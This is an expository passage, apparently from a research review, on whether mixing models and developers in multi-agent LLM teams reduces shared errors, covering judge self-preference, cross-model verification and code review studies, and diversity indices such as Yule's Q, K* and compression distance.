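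In the first three designs, interaction helped teams of identical models and hurt mixed ones. Ann and colleagues call this loss the interaction tax. Their explanation is that members move towards the first full solution they see and abandon their own approaches. A mixed team has more to lose, because the best of three different attempts is already a strong result. (In a fifth design, where one model plans and others carry out the parts, both kinds of team lost heavily.)

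The evidence that solutions converge is weaker than the evidence from the scores. Ann and colleagues report that the average distance between solutions fell from 0.315 before interaction to 0.229 afterwards. But in their detailed results, both numbers come from the fourth design, the first without the combining step and the second with it. The distance for debate was 0.312, almost the same as for independent work. Independent attempts by one model were also 0.312 apart, so by this measure the mixed team was hardly more varied than a single model to begin with.

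Much of the benefit of mixing models also came from one problem, associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Using different models raised the score by an average of 0.188 across three problems, but when Ann and colleagues left out the Erdős problem, the gain fell to 0.014, which is indistinguishable from zero. GPT-4o gave the same simple solution to the Erdős problem every time, and that solution scored far higher than the typical attempt by Claude or Gemini. The mixed team did well on this problem because it included GPT-4o.

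Reading one another's work isn't always harmful. When the task was to pack valuable items into a bag without exceeding a weight limit, debating teams of different models produced a valid solution in all ten runs, while teams of identical models did so in two of ten. When the task was to choose numbers from 1 to 100 so that no three were evenly spaced, the mixed teams succeeded in none of ten runs and the teams of identical models in six. Ann and colleagues think the results differ because mistakes are easier to find in the first task. A critic can add up the weights and suggest removing an item, but finding three evenly spaced numbers in a long list takes more work.

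### Comparisons that separate models from developers

The mixed teams in *The Interaction Tax* have three models and three developers, like the mixed team of doctors. A few other experiments change one count and hold the other fixed. The clearest is *FORUM* (Sato, Sanda and colleagues, 2026), in which models find objects in pictures. Each model reads a description, such as a car that isn't silver, and draws a box around the matching object. The pictures also contain similar objects meant to mislead the models. The system finds the region that the most models agree on and returns one of their boxes.

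| Three boxes from | Average member's score | Team's score |
|---|---|---|
| One Qwen model, asked three times | 49.9 | 50.4 |
| Three Qwen models | 50.0 | 52.5 |
| Three models from Alibaba, Google and Z.ai | 49.2 | 54.6 |

Changing from one model to three from the same developer added 2.1 points, and changing to three models from three developers added another 2.1. The three-developer team did best even though its members were slightly weaker on average. Their errors were also less correlated, at 0.47 compared with 0.62 for the three Qwen models. This is good evidence that using models from different developers can help more than using different models from one developer, at least for this task.

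But Sato and colleagues tested only one team of each kind in this comparison, and the choice of models matters too. When they tested every pair from the three-developer team, the scores ranged from 51.2 to 54.1. Each pair has two models and two developers, but the gap between the best and worst pair is larger than the gain from either change in the table.

Other studies contain similar comparisons, although their authors designed them for other purposes:

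| Study | Held fixed | Changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Two models, three answers each | One developer to two | 56.6% to 57.8% |
| Maryanskyy and colleagues | Three models, judges choose | Two developers to three | Win rate 0.73 to 0.61 |
| Bugaud | Eight model families | 8 models to 17 | Gain of 0 to 0.74 points |

In the first comparison, a DeepSeek model replaced a Qwen mathematics model as the partner of a general Qwen model. The DeepSeek model was about 4 points more accurate on its own, which could easily account for the 1.2-point gain.

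In the second, the team with fewer developers did better. It had Claude Haiku in place of GPT-5.4, a surprising result given that Haiku is much weaker. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that a weak member makes the best answer easier to recognise, but they had not planned this comparison in advance and they treat it as exploratory. (The win rates are those from the independent judges.)

Bugaud compared teams of vision-language models. A team with the best model from each of eight families matched the full team of 17 on one set of questions, came within 0.07 points on another, and was 0.74 points worse on a third. The nine extra models therefore added little, as one would expect if models within a family mostly make the same errors. But keeping the best member of each family also raised the smaller team's average quality, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of models.

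The strongest claim for counting developers comes from *Model Diversity Over Model Size* (Soria, 2026). Researchers often sort people's written survey answers into categories, and LLMs tend to assign too many categories when an answer is ambiguous. Soria tested 16 models from six developers on 3,208 survey responses that people had already sorted. When a category counted only if every model assigned it, the false positive rate in the most ambiguous categories fell from 50% to 3%. Three cheap models from different developers beat GPT-5. Mixing developers helped, but mixing model sizes from one family or making a model's answers more random did not.

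Requiring a unanimous vote is almost certain to reduce false positives, since adding a voter can remove a category but never add one. If each model wrongly assigned a category half the time and their errors were independent, three models would all do so 12.5% of the time and five models 3.1% of the time. However, a single dissenting model can also remove a correct category. Because the reduction is expected, the more interesting result is that models from one family failed to produce it, which suggests that they were over-assigning the same categories to the same answers.

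Soria agrees with Sato and colleagues that mixing developers helped, but they disagree about whether adding a second model from the same developer did. This may be because Soria varied size within a family, and different sizes of one release may share most of their training. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* provides a counterexample, though. Of the six arrangements it compared, the one that gained most from replacing a judge, 10.0 points, paired large Qwen models with a smaller Qwen auditor. The auditor's errors also overlapped least with those of the large Qwen judge it replaced. The variety came from pairing a reluctant model with a decisive one from the same developer.

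## Does it matter which role gets which model?

Which role gets which model can matter a great deal. A count gives every role the same weight, but a checker that misses whatever its writer missed adds little, and a judge that picks the final answer can discard good work from every other role. Two systems can have the same models and the same diversity scores but differ in how many mistakes they let through, as Counsel's two-developer committees did when different models took the critics' roles.

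### The share of checking links that cross developers

Suppose a system has two writers and two checkers, and each checker reviews one writer's work. Two roles run on Claude Opus 5.5 and two on GPT-6.2 Astra, so the developer score is 2/4 = 0.5. Here are two ways to assign the models:

| Arrangement | Writer 1 | Checker 1 | Writer 2 | Checker 2 | Developer score | Links that cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
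| Matched | Claude | Claude | GPT | GPT | 0.5 | 0 of 2 |
| Crossed | Claude | GPT | GPT | Claude | 0.5 | 2 of 2 |

Both arrangements also have the same model score and effective number of developers. But in the matched arrangement, a weakness common to Claude models affects the first writer and the only role that checks its work.

To record the difference, call it a checking link whenever one role reviews, scores or chooses among another role's outputs. The share of checking links that cross developers is

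(links between roles with different developers) / (all checking links)

This share is 0 for the matched arrangement and 1 for the crossed one. Verification Design requires a checker to come from a different family than the model it checks, which amounts to requiring a share of 1 when the share is computed by family instead of developer.

The share depends on who checks whom, so a list of roles and models isn't enough to compute it. If each checker reviewed both writers, there would be four links and two would cross developers, whichever arrangement the designer chose. A judge that picks among three writers' answers has three links, and the share is 2/3 if the judge has the same developer as one of the writers. The share is undefined for a system without checkers. It also gives a reviewer that can block a release the same weight as one that only makes suggestions, so it helps to state separately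 which developer's model has the final say. That role needs particular care because the benefit of varied answers depends on how well the judge picks among them.

In the earlier example, a writer makes 20 mistakes in 100 answers, and an equally accurate checker catches only the mistakes it wouldn't have made itself. With the error correlations from *LLMs as a Jury*, the checker would miss about 15 of the 20 if it ran on the writer's model, 12 on another model from the same family, and 11 or 12 on a model from a different family. By this estimate, most of the benefit of crossing comes from switching to another model, even one from the same family. But a checker sees the writer's answer before giving its verdict, and it may accept some writers' answers too readily.

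### Judges that favour their own family

Kim and colleagues tested a simple kind of judge that uses its own answers as the answer key. On the Helm leaderboard, they had the most accurate model from each developer grade the other models, then compared the grades with the models' true accuracy. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own developer, and underrated stronger ones.

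Shared errors explain both results. The judge wrongly credits a model when both give the same wrong answer, and wrongly penalises it when only the model is right. So the amount by which the judge overrates a model is

(both wrong, same answer) − (judge wrong, model right)

Say the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and a weaker model gets 60. Both are right on 55, and both are wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer to 9 of those 15, the judge, which marks answers right when they match its own, gives the model a grade of 55 + 9 = 64. If having the same developer raises the 9 to 12, the grade is 67. A stronger model gets 90 right, 78 of them along with the judge, and matches the judge's wrong answer on 5 others. Its grade is 83, because the judge marks 12 of its correct answers wrong. The stronger model's lead over the weaker one is 30 points in accuracy but 16 in the judge's grades.

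Judges in multi-agent systems more often read two answers and pick the better one. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied judges of this kind from four open model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. No judge assessed its own text. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from every family compared every pair of families' answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

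The table shows how often each family's answers won, with ties counted as half a win.

| Answers from | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

All four judges favoured their own family's answers, by 6.7 points on average. Measuring this bias requires comparing different judges on the same answers, because one judge's preferences also reflect the quality of the answers. The Qwen judge preferred Qwen's answers to the others' by 16 points, but much of that was because Qwen's answers were better. The Yi judge, considered alone, would appear unbiased because Yi's answers were the weakest.

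Familiarity may explain part of the preference. An LLM assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and these judges gave tokens in their own family's answers about twice the probability of tokens in other answers. When Awuni and colleagues allowed for this in a regression, the same-family effect fell by 61%. They don't conclude that familiarity causes 61% of the bias, since something else could make an answer both more predictable and more appealing to the judge. A direct test would vary the answers' predictability while keeping their quality the same.

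The family preference remained after a check against human ratings of quality, but in 55% of comparisons the judge picked a different winner when the answers swapped places. Awuni and colleagues counted these cases as ties, which probably makes the preference look smaller than it is. The models are fairly old, and the prompts were open-ended, with no code or mathematics to check. Each family came from a different developer, so the experiment can't show whether Google's Gemini would favour Google's Gemma.

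### Verifying answers that are right or wrong

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on tasks with known answers, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. They had models check their own solutions, solutions from other models in the same family and solutions from other families.

They measured the benefit by "verifier gain". Imagine that a system keeps asking the solver for new solutions until the verifier accepts one. In the long run, the accuracy of the accepted solutions equals the verifier's precision, the share of solutions it accepts that are correct. The gain is

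precision − solver's accuracy

Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 problems right, and the verifier accepts 54 of the correct solutions and 16 of the wrong ones. The verifier's precision is 54/70 = 77%, a gain of 17 points over the solver's 60% accuracy. If the verifier accepts 28 wrong solutions instead of 16, its precision falls to 54/82 = 66% and the gain shrinks to 6 points.

Gains were smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked solutions from other model families. Accurate solvers were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family. Verifiers also accepted more wrong solutions when the solver's text resembled their own, even when the two models came from different families. Strong reasoning models such as Qwen3 gained almost nothing from checking their own work, perhaps because they had already checked it while solving the problem.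 Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

This is some of the best evidence for mixing model families, but it has two weaknesses as evidence for mixing developers. Lu and colleagues count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as different families, and do the same for the versions of each model before and after its final training, so some of their cross-family pairs have the same developer. Part of the larger gain may also come from differences in accuracy, because a strong model that checks other families will often be checking weaker solvers, which leave more mistakes to filter out.

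A strong verifier can also make crossing look better than it is. *PROVE* (2026), a method for catching false answers about medical images, scored 0.821 when GPT-5.4 checked other models' answers and 0.726 when models checked their own, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But GPT-5.4 scored 0.801 on its own answers, while the other models scored about 0.65 on theirs, so most of the improvement could come from using a better verifier.

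### GitHub's Rubber Duck

In April 2026, GitHub introduced Rubber Duck, the critic in Copilot CLI. GitHub reported at the time that Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a GPT-5.4 critic closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult problems from real software projects.

The percentage alone doesn't give the size of the gain. Closing 74.7% of the gap would add 3.7 points if Opus led Sonnet by 5 points, but 1.5 if it led by 2. GitHub also reports that Sonnet with the critic scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone on problems that involved at least three files and would normally take 70 or more steps. In one case, the critic flagged a proposed scheduler that would exit immediately without running any jobs.

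GitHub attributes the benefit to the critic's different training, but reports no test with a Claude critic, which might also have noticed that the scheduler would exit. *VeriHarness* (2026), which presents a system for checking long tasks, lists several reasons why a model can find mistakes in its own work. A checker running on the same model can still concentrate on one claim, compare several attempts, look up evidence that the writer never consulted and follow a checklist based on past failures.

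To find out what the second developer adds, GitHub would have to compare at least four versions: Sonnet alone, Sonnet with a Sonnet critic, Sonnet with another Claude model as critic, and Sonnet with GPT-5.4 as critic. Testing GPT-5.4 alone would also help, because a strong critic might supply the solution itself. According to GitHub's documentation, though, the main agent in Copilot CLI decides what to do with the criticism, so Sonnet could still reject a good suggestion.

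A small trial in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (Xu and Chen, 2026) also lacks a same-developer reviewer for comparison. A Claude or OpenAI agent did a task, and the other developer's agent reviewed the answer. Another Claude model judged that eight of the 20 reviews raised something important. This shows that such reviews can be useful, but not that the reviewer needs to come from a different developer.

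### Code review with and without a second developer

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included the missing comparison, at least for reviewers that run on the writer's own model. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, they tested every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as writer and reviewer on 116 programming problems. The reviewer read the draft and submitted a final program but could not run any code.

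| Writer | No review | Reviewed by the same model | Reviewed by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5's drafts improved by 12.9 points when the same model reviewed them and by 18.1 points when Claude did. So about 70% of the improvement did not require a second developer. The remaining 5.2 points, or six of the 116 problems, could come from Claude's different training or from Claude being the better programmer.

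Adding a reviewer from a second developer made Claude's drafts worse overall. GPT-5.5 fixed three failing programs but broke 13 working ones, in some cases by discarding a sound approach and starting again. A reviewer that could only comment, like GitHub's, might have broken fewer. Both mixed pairs have a developer score of 1, and all their checking links cross developers, yet one scored 18.1 points higher than its writer alone and the other 8.6 points lower. The reviewer's ability relative to the writer's seems to have mattered more than either measure, and the best choice was to let Claude work alone.

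In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found that neither a second developer's model nor the original model in a fresh session was clearly the better reviewer. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work, each with five planted errors, and reviewers received only the finished pieces. The F1 scores below fall when a reviewer misses planted errors or raises other complaints.

| Reviewer | All work | Code | Tutorials | Presentation scripts |
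|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | 28.6 | 40.7 | 24.5 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1 | 29.8 | 40.7 | 25.8 |

The overall difference could be due to chance. Claude did better on code and GPT-5.4 on tutorials, though Song did not test whether those differences were significant.

The case for using both models was stronger. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. The scoring may also have disadvantaged Claude. The work was in Korean and the software matched keywords from the Korean answer key, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in this comparison were in English.

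Finding more bugs doesn't always lead to better code. In August 2026, the blogger clementzach tested two cheap models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, on about 400 short Python problems. The odds that a reviewer spotted a real bug were about a third lower when it used the same model as the writer. But nearly the same share of programs were still wrong after review whether the models matched or differed, because reviews rarely turned a broken program into a working one.

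The largest of these tests uses current models. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had ten models review one another's code and their own without being told which model wrote it. Each reviewed 1,090 wrong programs and 1,090 correct ones, and could write and run its own tests. The wrong programs came from agents that had already submitted them as finished.

| Reviewer | Accepted its own wrong code | Accepted others' wrong code |
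|---|---|---|
| Three GPT models | 68–82% | 37–52% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94% | 88% |
| GLM-5.3 | 98% | 94% |

The other four models showed no clear difference. Changing the writer made a large difference for the GPT models, but mostly because they became stricter about correct and wrong code alike. They rejected 45–61% of other models' correct code, compared with 14–34% of their own. A team that had them check other models' code would catch more mistakes but also throw away a lot of good work. Having Opus 5.5 check other models' code helped more because it rarely rejected correct code, though it still accepted three quarters of their wrong programs.

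Cuadron and Gupta describe the GPT reviewers as strict with every author except themselves. This suggests that using a different GPT model as the reviewer would avoid most of the leniency, even though both models come from the same developer. However, no choice of reviewer made review reliable. Overall, the verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Running tests that the agents hadn't written helped more. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code from the last, and ran hidden tests after every request. When agents received a single message that verification had failed and had one chance to fix the code, the share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%. These tests are ordinary code, so they don't add to a count of models or developers or create a checking link.

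## What do measured diversity scores show that a count cannot?

A measured score can show that two models from different developers make the same mistakes, or that two models from one developer don't. A count can't show this because it treats any two developers as equally different. But measuring requires test questions and has to be repeated when a model changes. Teams chosen using these scores have also so far been only slightly better than teams chosen for accuracy.

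### An index that allows for similarity

The inverse Simpson index treats two models as either identical or completely different. Ecologists have the same problem with species, since two kinds of finch add less variety to an island than a finch and a lizard do. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, present a family of indices that allow for partial similarity. One of them is

1 / Σ *pᵢpⱼZᵢⱼ*

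Here *pᵢ* is model *i*'s share of the roles, and *Zᵢⱼ* is the similarity between models *i* and *j*, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The sum covers every ordered pair of models, including each model paired with itself, so it equals the average similarity of two roles drawn at random.

*Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) derives the family from the ordinary indices. Those implicitly use a similarity table with 1 for each species paired with itself and 0 everywhere else, and Leinster and Cobbold allow any other table in its place. Several measures from earlier sections are therefore special cases:

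| Similarity between different models | Shares | The index equals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for every pair | Equal | The number of models |
| 0 for every pair | Any | The effective number of models |
| 1 within a developer, 0 between developers | Any | The effective number of developers |
| *r* for every pair | Equal | The effective number of votes |

We can check the last row by giving each of *k* models a share of 1/*k*. The sum is then (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*, and its reciprocal is the formula for effective votes.

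The third row shows the similarities implied by a count of developers, which are 1 for two models from the same developer and 0 for two from different developers. In Chen's mixed question set, the average error correlation was 0.53 for models from the same developer and 0.46 for models from different developers.

Suppose that a team has three models with equal shares, two of them from one developer. The two related models have a similarity of 0.53, and the other two pairs have 0.46. The nine terms add up to

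(3 + 2 × 0.53 + 2 × 0.46 + 2 × 0.46) / 9 = 5.9 / 9 = 0.656

so the index is 1/0.656 = 1.53. With the same two correlations, other teams of three get similar results:

| Three models from | Models | Developers | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 3 | 1 | 1.46 |
| Two developers | 3 | 2 | 1.53 |
| Three developers | 3 | 3 | 1.56 |

Tripling the number of developers raises the index by only 7%. But these are averages, and the main reason to measure is that particular pairs can be far from average. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave almost all the same wrong answers, so their similarity would be close to 1 even though they have different developers.

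The index also treats a model and its renamed copy as the same model. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) lists properties that ecologists want from a diversity measure, including that merging two identical species should leave the result unchanged. Suppose someone adds a fourth role to the two-developer team and fills it with a renamed copy of one of the two related models. A count of names rises from three to four, but the index falls from 1.53 to 1.47 because half of the roles now run on the same model. The result is the same whether the copy has its own row in the table or shares the original's.

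*When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) adapts hierarchic social entropy, a measure first proposed for robot swarms, to groups of language models. The measure sorts the models into clusters by behaviour at a series of thresholds, from strict to loose, and combines the results. Nobody therefore has to decide how alike two models must be to count as one, which is the hardest decision in counting.

These indices are only as reliable as the similarities they use. Error correlations already have a natural scale, but many other measures are distances that have to be converted to similarities. A common conversion is *Z* = exp(−*uD*), where *Z* is the similarity, *D* is the distance and *u* is a scaling factor the user chooses. If three models are all 0.5 apart, the index is 1.36 with *u* = 1 and 2.58 with *u* = 5, so scores that use different scaling factors can't be compared.

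### Choosing a team by its shared errors

C²-MAS, the method presented in *Which Models Work Well Together?*, chooses a team by running every candidate model on practice questions and combining each model's accuracy with two measures of how pairs of models differ.

The first is Yule's *Q*, which measures shared errors. If two models are both right on *a* questions, both wrong on *d*, and disagree in the two possible ways on *b* and *c*, then

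*Q* = (*ad* − *bc*) / (*ad* + *bc*)

Like the error correlation, *Q* is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical, but the two measures differ between those extremes. Two models that each miss 20 of 100 questions, including 12 that both miss, have an error correlation of 0.5. Their *Q* is (72 × 12 − 8 × 8)/(72 × 12 + 8 × 8) = 0.86, so using *Q* in the formula for effective votes would give the wrong result.

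*Q* does have one advantage over error correlation. When a weak model repeats all of a strong one's mistakes and adds many of its own, their error correlation can be well below 1, but their *Q* is still 1, which shows that the weak model can't correct any of the strong one's mistakes.

The second measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares the probabilities that two models give to the possible answers. It runs from 0, when the probabilities are identical, to 1, when the models favour entirely different answers. Suppose that A is the right answer and two models give these probabilities:

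| | A (right) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Second model | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both models choose a wrong answer, but the average of their probabilities favours the right one. The divergence between them is 0.6. If both had preferred B, the divergence would have been 0 and the average would have been wrong. So averaging probabilities can give the right answer even when every model is wrong, which voting can't do.

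C²-MAS puts accuracy and the two measures on a common scale and adds them, with a weight of 1 for accuracy, 0.13 for unrelated errors and 0.05 for divergence. It then searches greedily. Starting from each candidate in turn, it adds whichever model raises the total most until the team has three members, and keeps the best team found. (Eleven candidates form only 165 teams of three, so a computer could easily check them all. The shortcut is for larger pools.)

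The 11 candidates are open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer. Every team therefore has a model score and a developer score of 1.0, and neither score helps in choosing between them. The table shows how accurate the teams were when a small trained model combined their members' probabilities.

| Team of three | Seven main tests | Six further tests |
|---|---|---|
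| Chosen at random (average) | 71.9% | 61.1% |
| Chosen for accuracy alone | 74.7% | 66.4% |
| Chosen by C²-MAS | 75.5% | 66.7% |

On the main tests, C²-MAS beat the random teams by 3.6 points, but choosing for accuracy alone accounts for 2.8 of them. The diversity measures added the other 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 1.2.

Some gains were larger than that average. On four of the seven tests, C²-MAS picked the same team as selection by accuracy alone. On the other three, it replaced one member and the team scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it replaced InternLM3 with GLM-4. The team improved by 2.4 points, although GLM-4 on its own was 1.5 points less accurate than InternLM3.

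On the six further tests, where the measures of difference were taken from the original seven, the gain fell to 0.3 points. Measurements of shared errors on one set of tasks are apparently of limited use on another. The gain also depended on how the team combined its answers. When the system multiplied the members' probabilities together, C²-MAS teams scored 64.6%, slightly below the 64.9% scored by teams chosen for accuracy.

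### Choosing a team by the information it adds

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, choose teams by mutual information, which measures how much a team's answers reduce uncertainty about the correct one. Their method starts with the most informative model and repeatedly adds the one whose answers most reduce the remaining uncertainty. They prove that if the models' errors were independent, the best team would consist of the most accurate models.

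They tested the method with 12 models on medical exam questions converted to yes-or-no form. They also tried a simpler rule that scores a model higher for being informative and lower for giving answers similar to the rest of the team's. The table compares teams of five. The developer scores are for the members chosen in one representative run, while the error rates are averages over many runs.

| How the team was chosen | Developers | Developer score | Error rate |
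|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 2 | 0.4 | 17.0% |
| Mutual information | 4 | 0.8 | 16.3% |
| Penalty for similar answers | 4 | 0.8 | About 17.3% |

The first two rows support counting developers. Four of the five most accurate models came from OpenAI, and the second team, which did better, replaced two of those four with models from other developers. But the third team has the same developer score as the second and did worse than the first. Its members averaged 72% accuracy on their own, compared with 78% for the second team's members, because the rule had brought in small models such as Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-nano.

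The simpler rule of penalising all agreement also penalises accuracy, because accurate models often agree on the correct answer. A useful measure has to separate shared mistakes from shared correct answers, which requires an answer key.

It also requires a lot of data. To combine yes-or-no answers from 12 models, Turkmen and colleagues estimated how likely "yes" was to be correct for each of the 4,096 possible answer patterns. They had about 6,700 questions, so many patterns appeared rarely or never. All 12 models together did worse than a well-chosen set of five.

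### Diversity without an answer key

Many tasks, such as planning a project, have no answer key. For these tasks, *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score called the effective channel count, *K**, which uses only the text of a team's outputs to estimate how many different lines of reasoning they contain.

An embedding model first turns each output into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The next step is to compute the cosine similarity of every pair of lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarities form a square table. Dividing it by the number of outputs and finding its eigenvalues (numbers that describe how the table's content is spread over independent directions) gives

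*K** = 2^(−Σ *λ* log₂ *λ*)

where the *λ*'s are the eigenvalues, which add up to 1. This is the same calculation as the Vendi score.

For two outputs with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. If *s* is 0.9, they are 0.95 and 0.05, and *K** is 1.22, on a scale from 1 for identical outputs to 2 for unrelated ones. Leinster and Cobbold's index gives 1.05 for the same pair, so two "effective numbers" can differ even when they use the same similarities.

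Yang and colleagues built teams of 2 to 16 agents from three open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and gave them seven tests of reasoning and knowledge. The agents within a team differed in model, in persona (such as "expert mathematician" or "careful logician"), in both or in neither. The main result is that two diverse agents can match or beat 16 identical ones. The table shows the results for voting.

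| What differs between agents | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Best accuracy at any size |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 65.5% |
| Personas | 8 | 66.0% |
| Models | 4 | 71.5% |
| Models and personas | 2 | 76.9% |

The two agents in the headline differ in both model and persona. Teams that differed only in model needed four agents. Debating teams needed the same numbers, except that those differing only in persona needed 12.

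The comparison also favours the mixed teams because the identical teams' accuracy is an average over three sets of runs, one for each model. If one model was much better than the others, 16 copies of it might have beaten the mixed pair. The result shows that mixing is better than picking one of these models at random, but a designer would usually test them first.

*K** tracked accuracy less well than a simple count in one important comparison. These are the results for voting teams on ARC, a set of school science questions:

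| What differs between agents | *K** | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | 81.3% |
| Personas | 1.35 | 81.5% |
| Models | 1.25 | 83.8% |
| Models and personas | 1.52 | 87.5% |

Personas raised *K** three times as much as different models did, but they hardly improved accuracy, probably because a persona changes how a model writes more than it changes what the model gets wrong. Someone choosing between the second and third teams by *K** would therefore have picked the less accurate one, whereas counting models or developers would have led them to the more accurate one.

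Yang and colleagues acknowledge that *K** measures differences in meaning, which may be irrelevant to the task. To find out whether the variety was useful, they calculated *K** separately for agents with right and wrong answers. The most accurate teams tended to have more variety among the agents with right answers. This split is a helpful diagnosis, but it requires knowing the correct answers, which *K** was designed not to need. They also found that *K** predicted accuracy well on reasoning tasks but poorly on tasks that mostly require knowledge.

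Scores based on text can also change when the models stay the same. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) measured the diversity of 15 models' responses under several phrasings of the same prompts. All five alternative phrasings raised overall diversity above the baseline, and telling the model to be a poet raised it most. The pattern was much the same with a second embedding model. A team's score therefore depends on its prompts as well as its models, and may no longer apply if the prompts change.

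### Predicting shared failures from ordinary text

If ordinary text could predict which models fail together, a designer could compare models without writing a test. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to make this prediction by compressing text. They collected about 190,000 responses, 50 from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts.

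Compression software shortens text by exploiting its patterns. If two responses share patterns, compressing them together saves more space than compressing them separately. For texts *x* and *y* with compressed sizes *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*), the normalised compression distance is

(*C*(*xy*) − the smaller of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)) / the larger of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)

Suppose two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately. If they compress to 700 bytes together, the distance is (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. If they share less and compress to 850 bytes together, it is 0.9.

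Two texts can also be close just because they use the same characters equally often. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes in each response, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled versions' distances didn't predict. They interpret what remains as "generative-process diversity", a sign of differences in how the models produce text.

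They then gave the models ten separate benchmarks and measured how often each of the 703 pairs chose the same wrong answer, corrected for chance. The more a pair's ordinary text differed, the fewer wrong answers the pair tended to share. The rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after allowing for the models' accuracy and for differences in meaning, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. The corrected rate of shared errors was 0.167 in the most similar group of pairs and about half that, 0.086, in the most different group.

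Differences in meaning, measured with embeddings, did much worse. After controlling only for accuracy, their correlation with shared errors was −0.019, indistinguishable from zero. This is another reason to be cautious about *K**, which also uses embeddings. However, Tieman and Markou used a different embedding model and compared pairs rather than teams.

A correlation of −0.216 is still weak, accounting for about 5% of the variation in how the pairs rank after controlling for the other factors. The result also depends on the analysis. Without the scrambling step, greater distance went with slightly more shared failure. When Tieman and Markou controlled for accuracy but not meaning, the correlation was −0.026, −0.110 or −0.143, depending on the statistical method.

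There is also no evidence yet that the measure predicts shared failure better than developer labels do. Tieman and Markou argue that a count of providers may overstate diversity, citing Kim and colleagues among others, but they didn't compare the measure with developer labels. They could do this with their existing data by adding "same developer" as another factor and checking how well each predicts shared failure. They also leave open whether choosing models that are far apart produces a better team.

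### Raising the score without improving the team

A count is easy to game. If a company requires a developer score of 0.75, a team with three roles and two developers scores 0.67 and fails. Adding a documentation writer from a third developer raises the score to 0.75, and the team passes without any change to how it checks its code. A weak model from a new developer counts as much as a strong one, and a renamed fine-tune may count as a new model if nobody looks into its origin.

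Measured scores can be gamed too. Take the team with an index of 1.53 and add a fourth member that guesses at random. Its errors are unrelated to everyone else's, so its similarity to each of them is 0, and the index becomes

16 / (5.9 + 1) = 2.32

The guesser has raised the measured diversity by half, but it would not improve the team's answers and might make a majority vote worse. *K** has the same weakness, since eccentric personas can easily raise it.

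The index prevents a copy from being passed off as a new model, a trick that works on a count. To stop the other tricks, a rule must also include accuracy. It could require each member to reach a minimum accuracy in its own role before it counts towards diversity, or it could judge diversity and accuracy together, as C²-MAS and Turkmen and colleagues do.

### When to count and when to measure

Counting models and developers takes almost no effort and can be done before a system has run. It also works when members do different jobs, while measuring their shared errors would require giving their models a common test. C²-MAS currently handles only multiple-choice questions, though the C²-MAS paper suggests extending it to code by checking which programs fail the same tests.

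Measuring error correlations takes more work than counting models, but each model has to answer the questions only once. With ten models, ten sets of answers are enough to calculate the correlations for all 45 pairs. When a new version of one model comes out, the designer can keep the other nine sets of answers, run the new version and recalculate its nine correlations.

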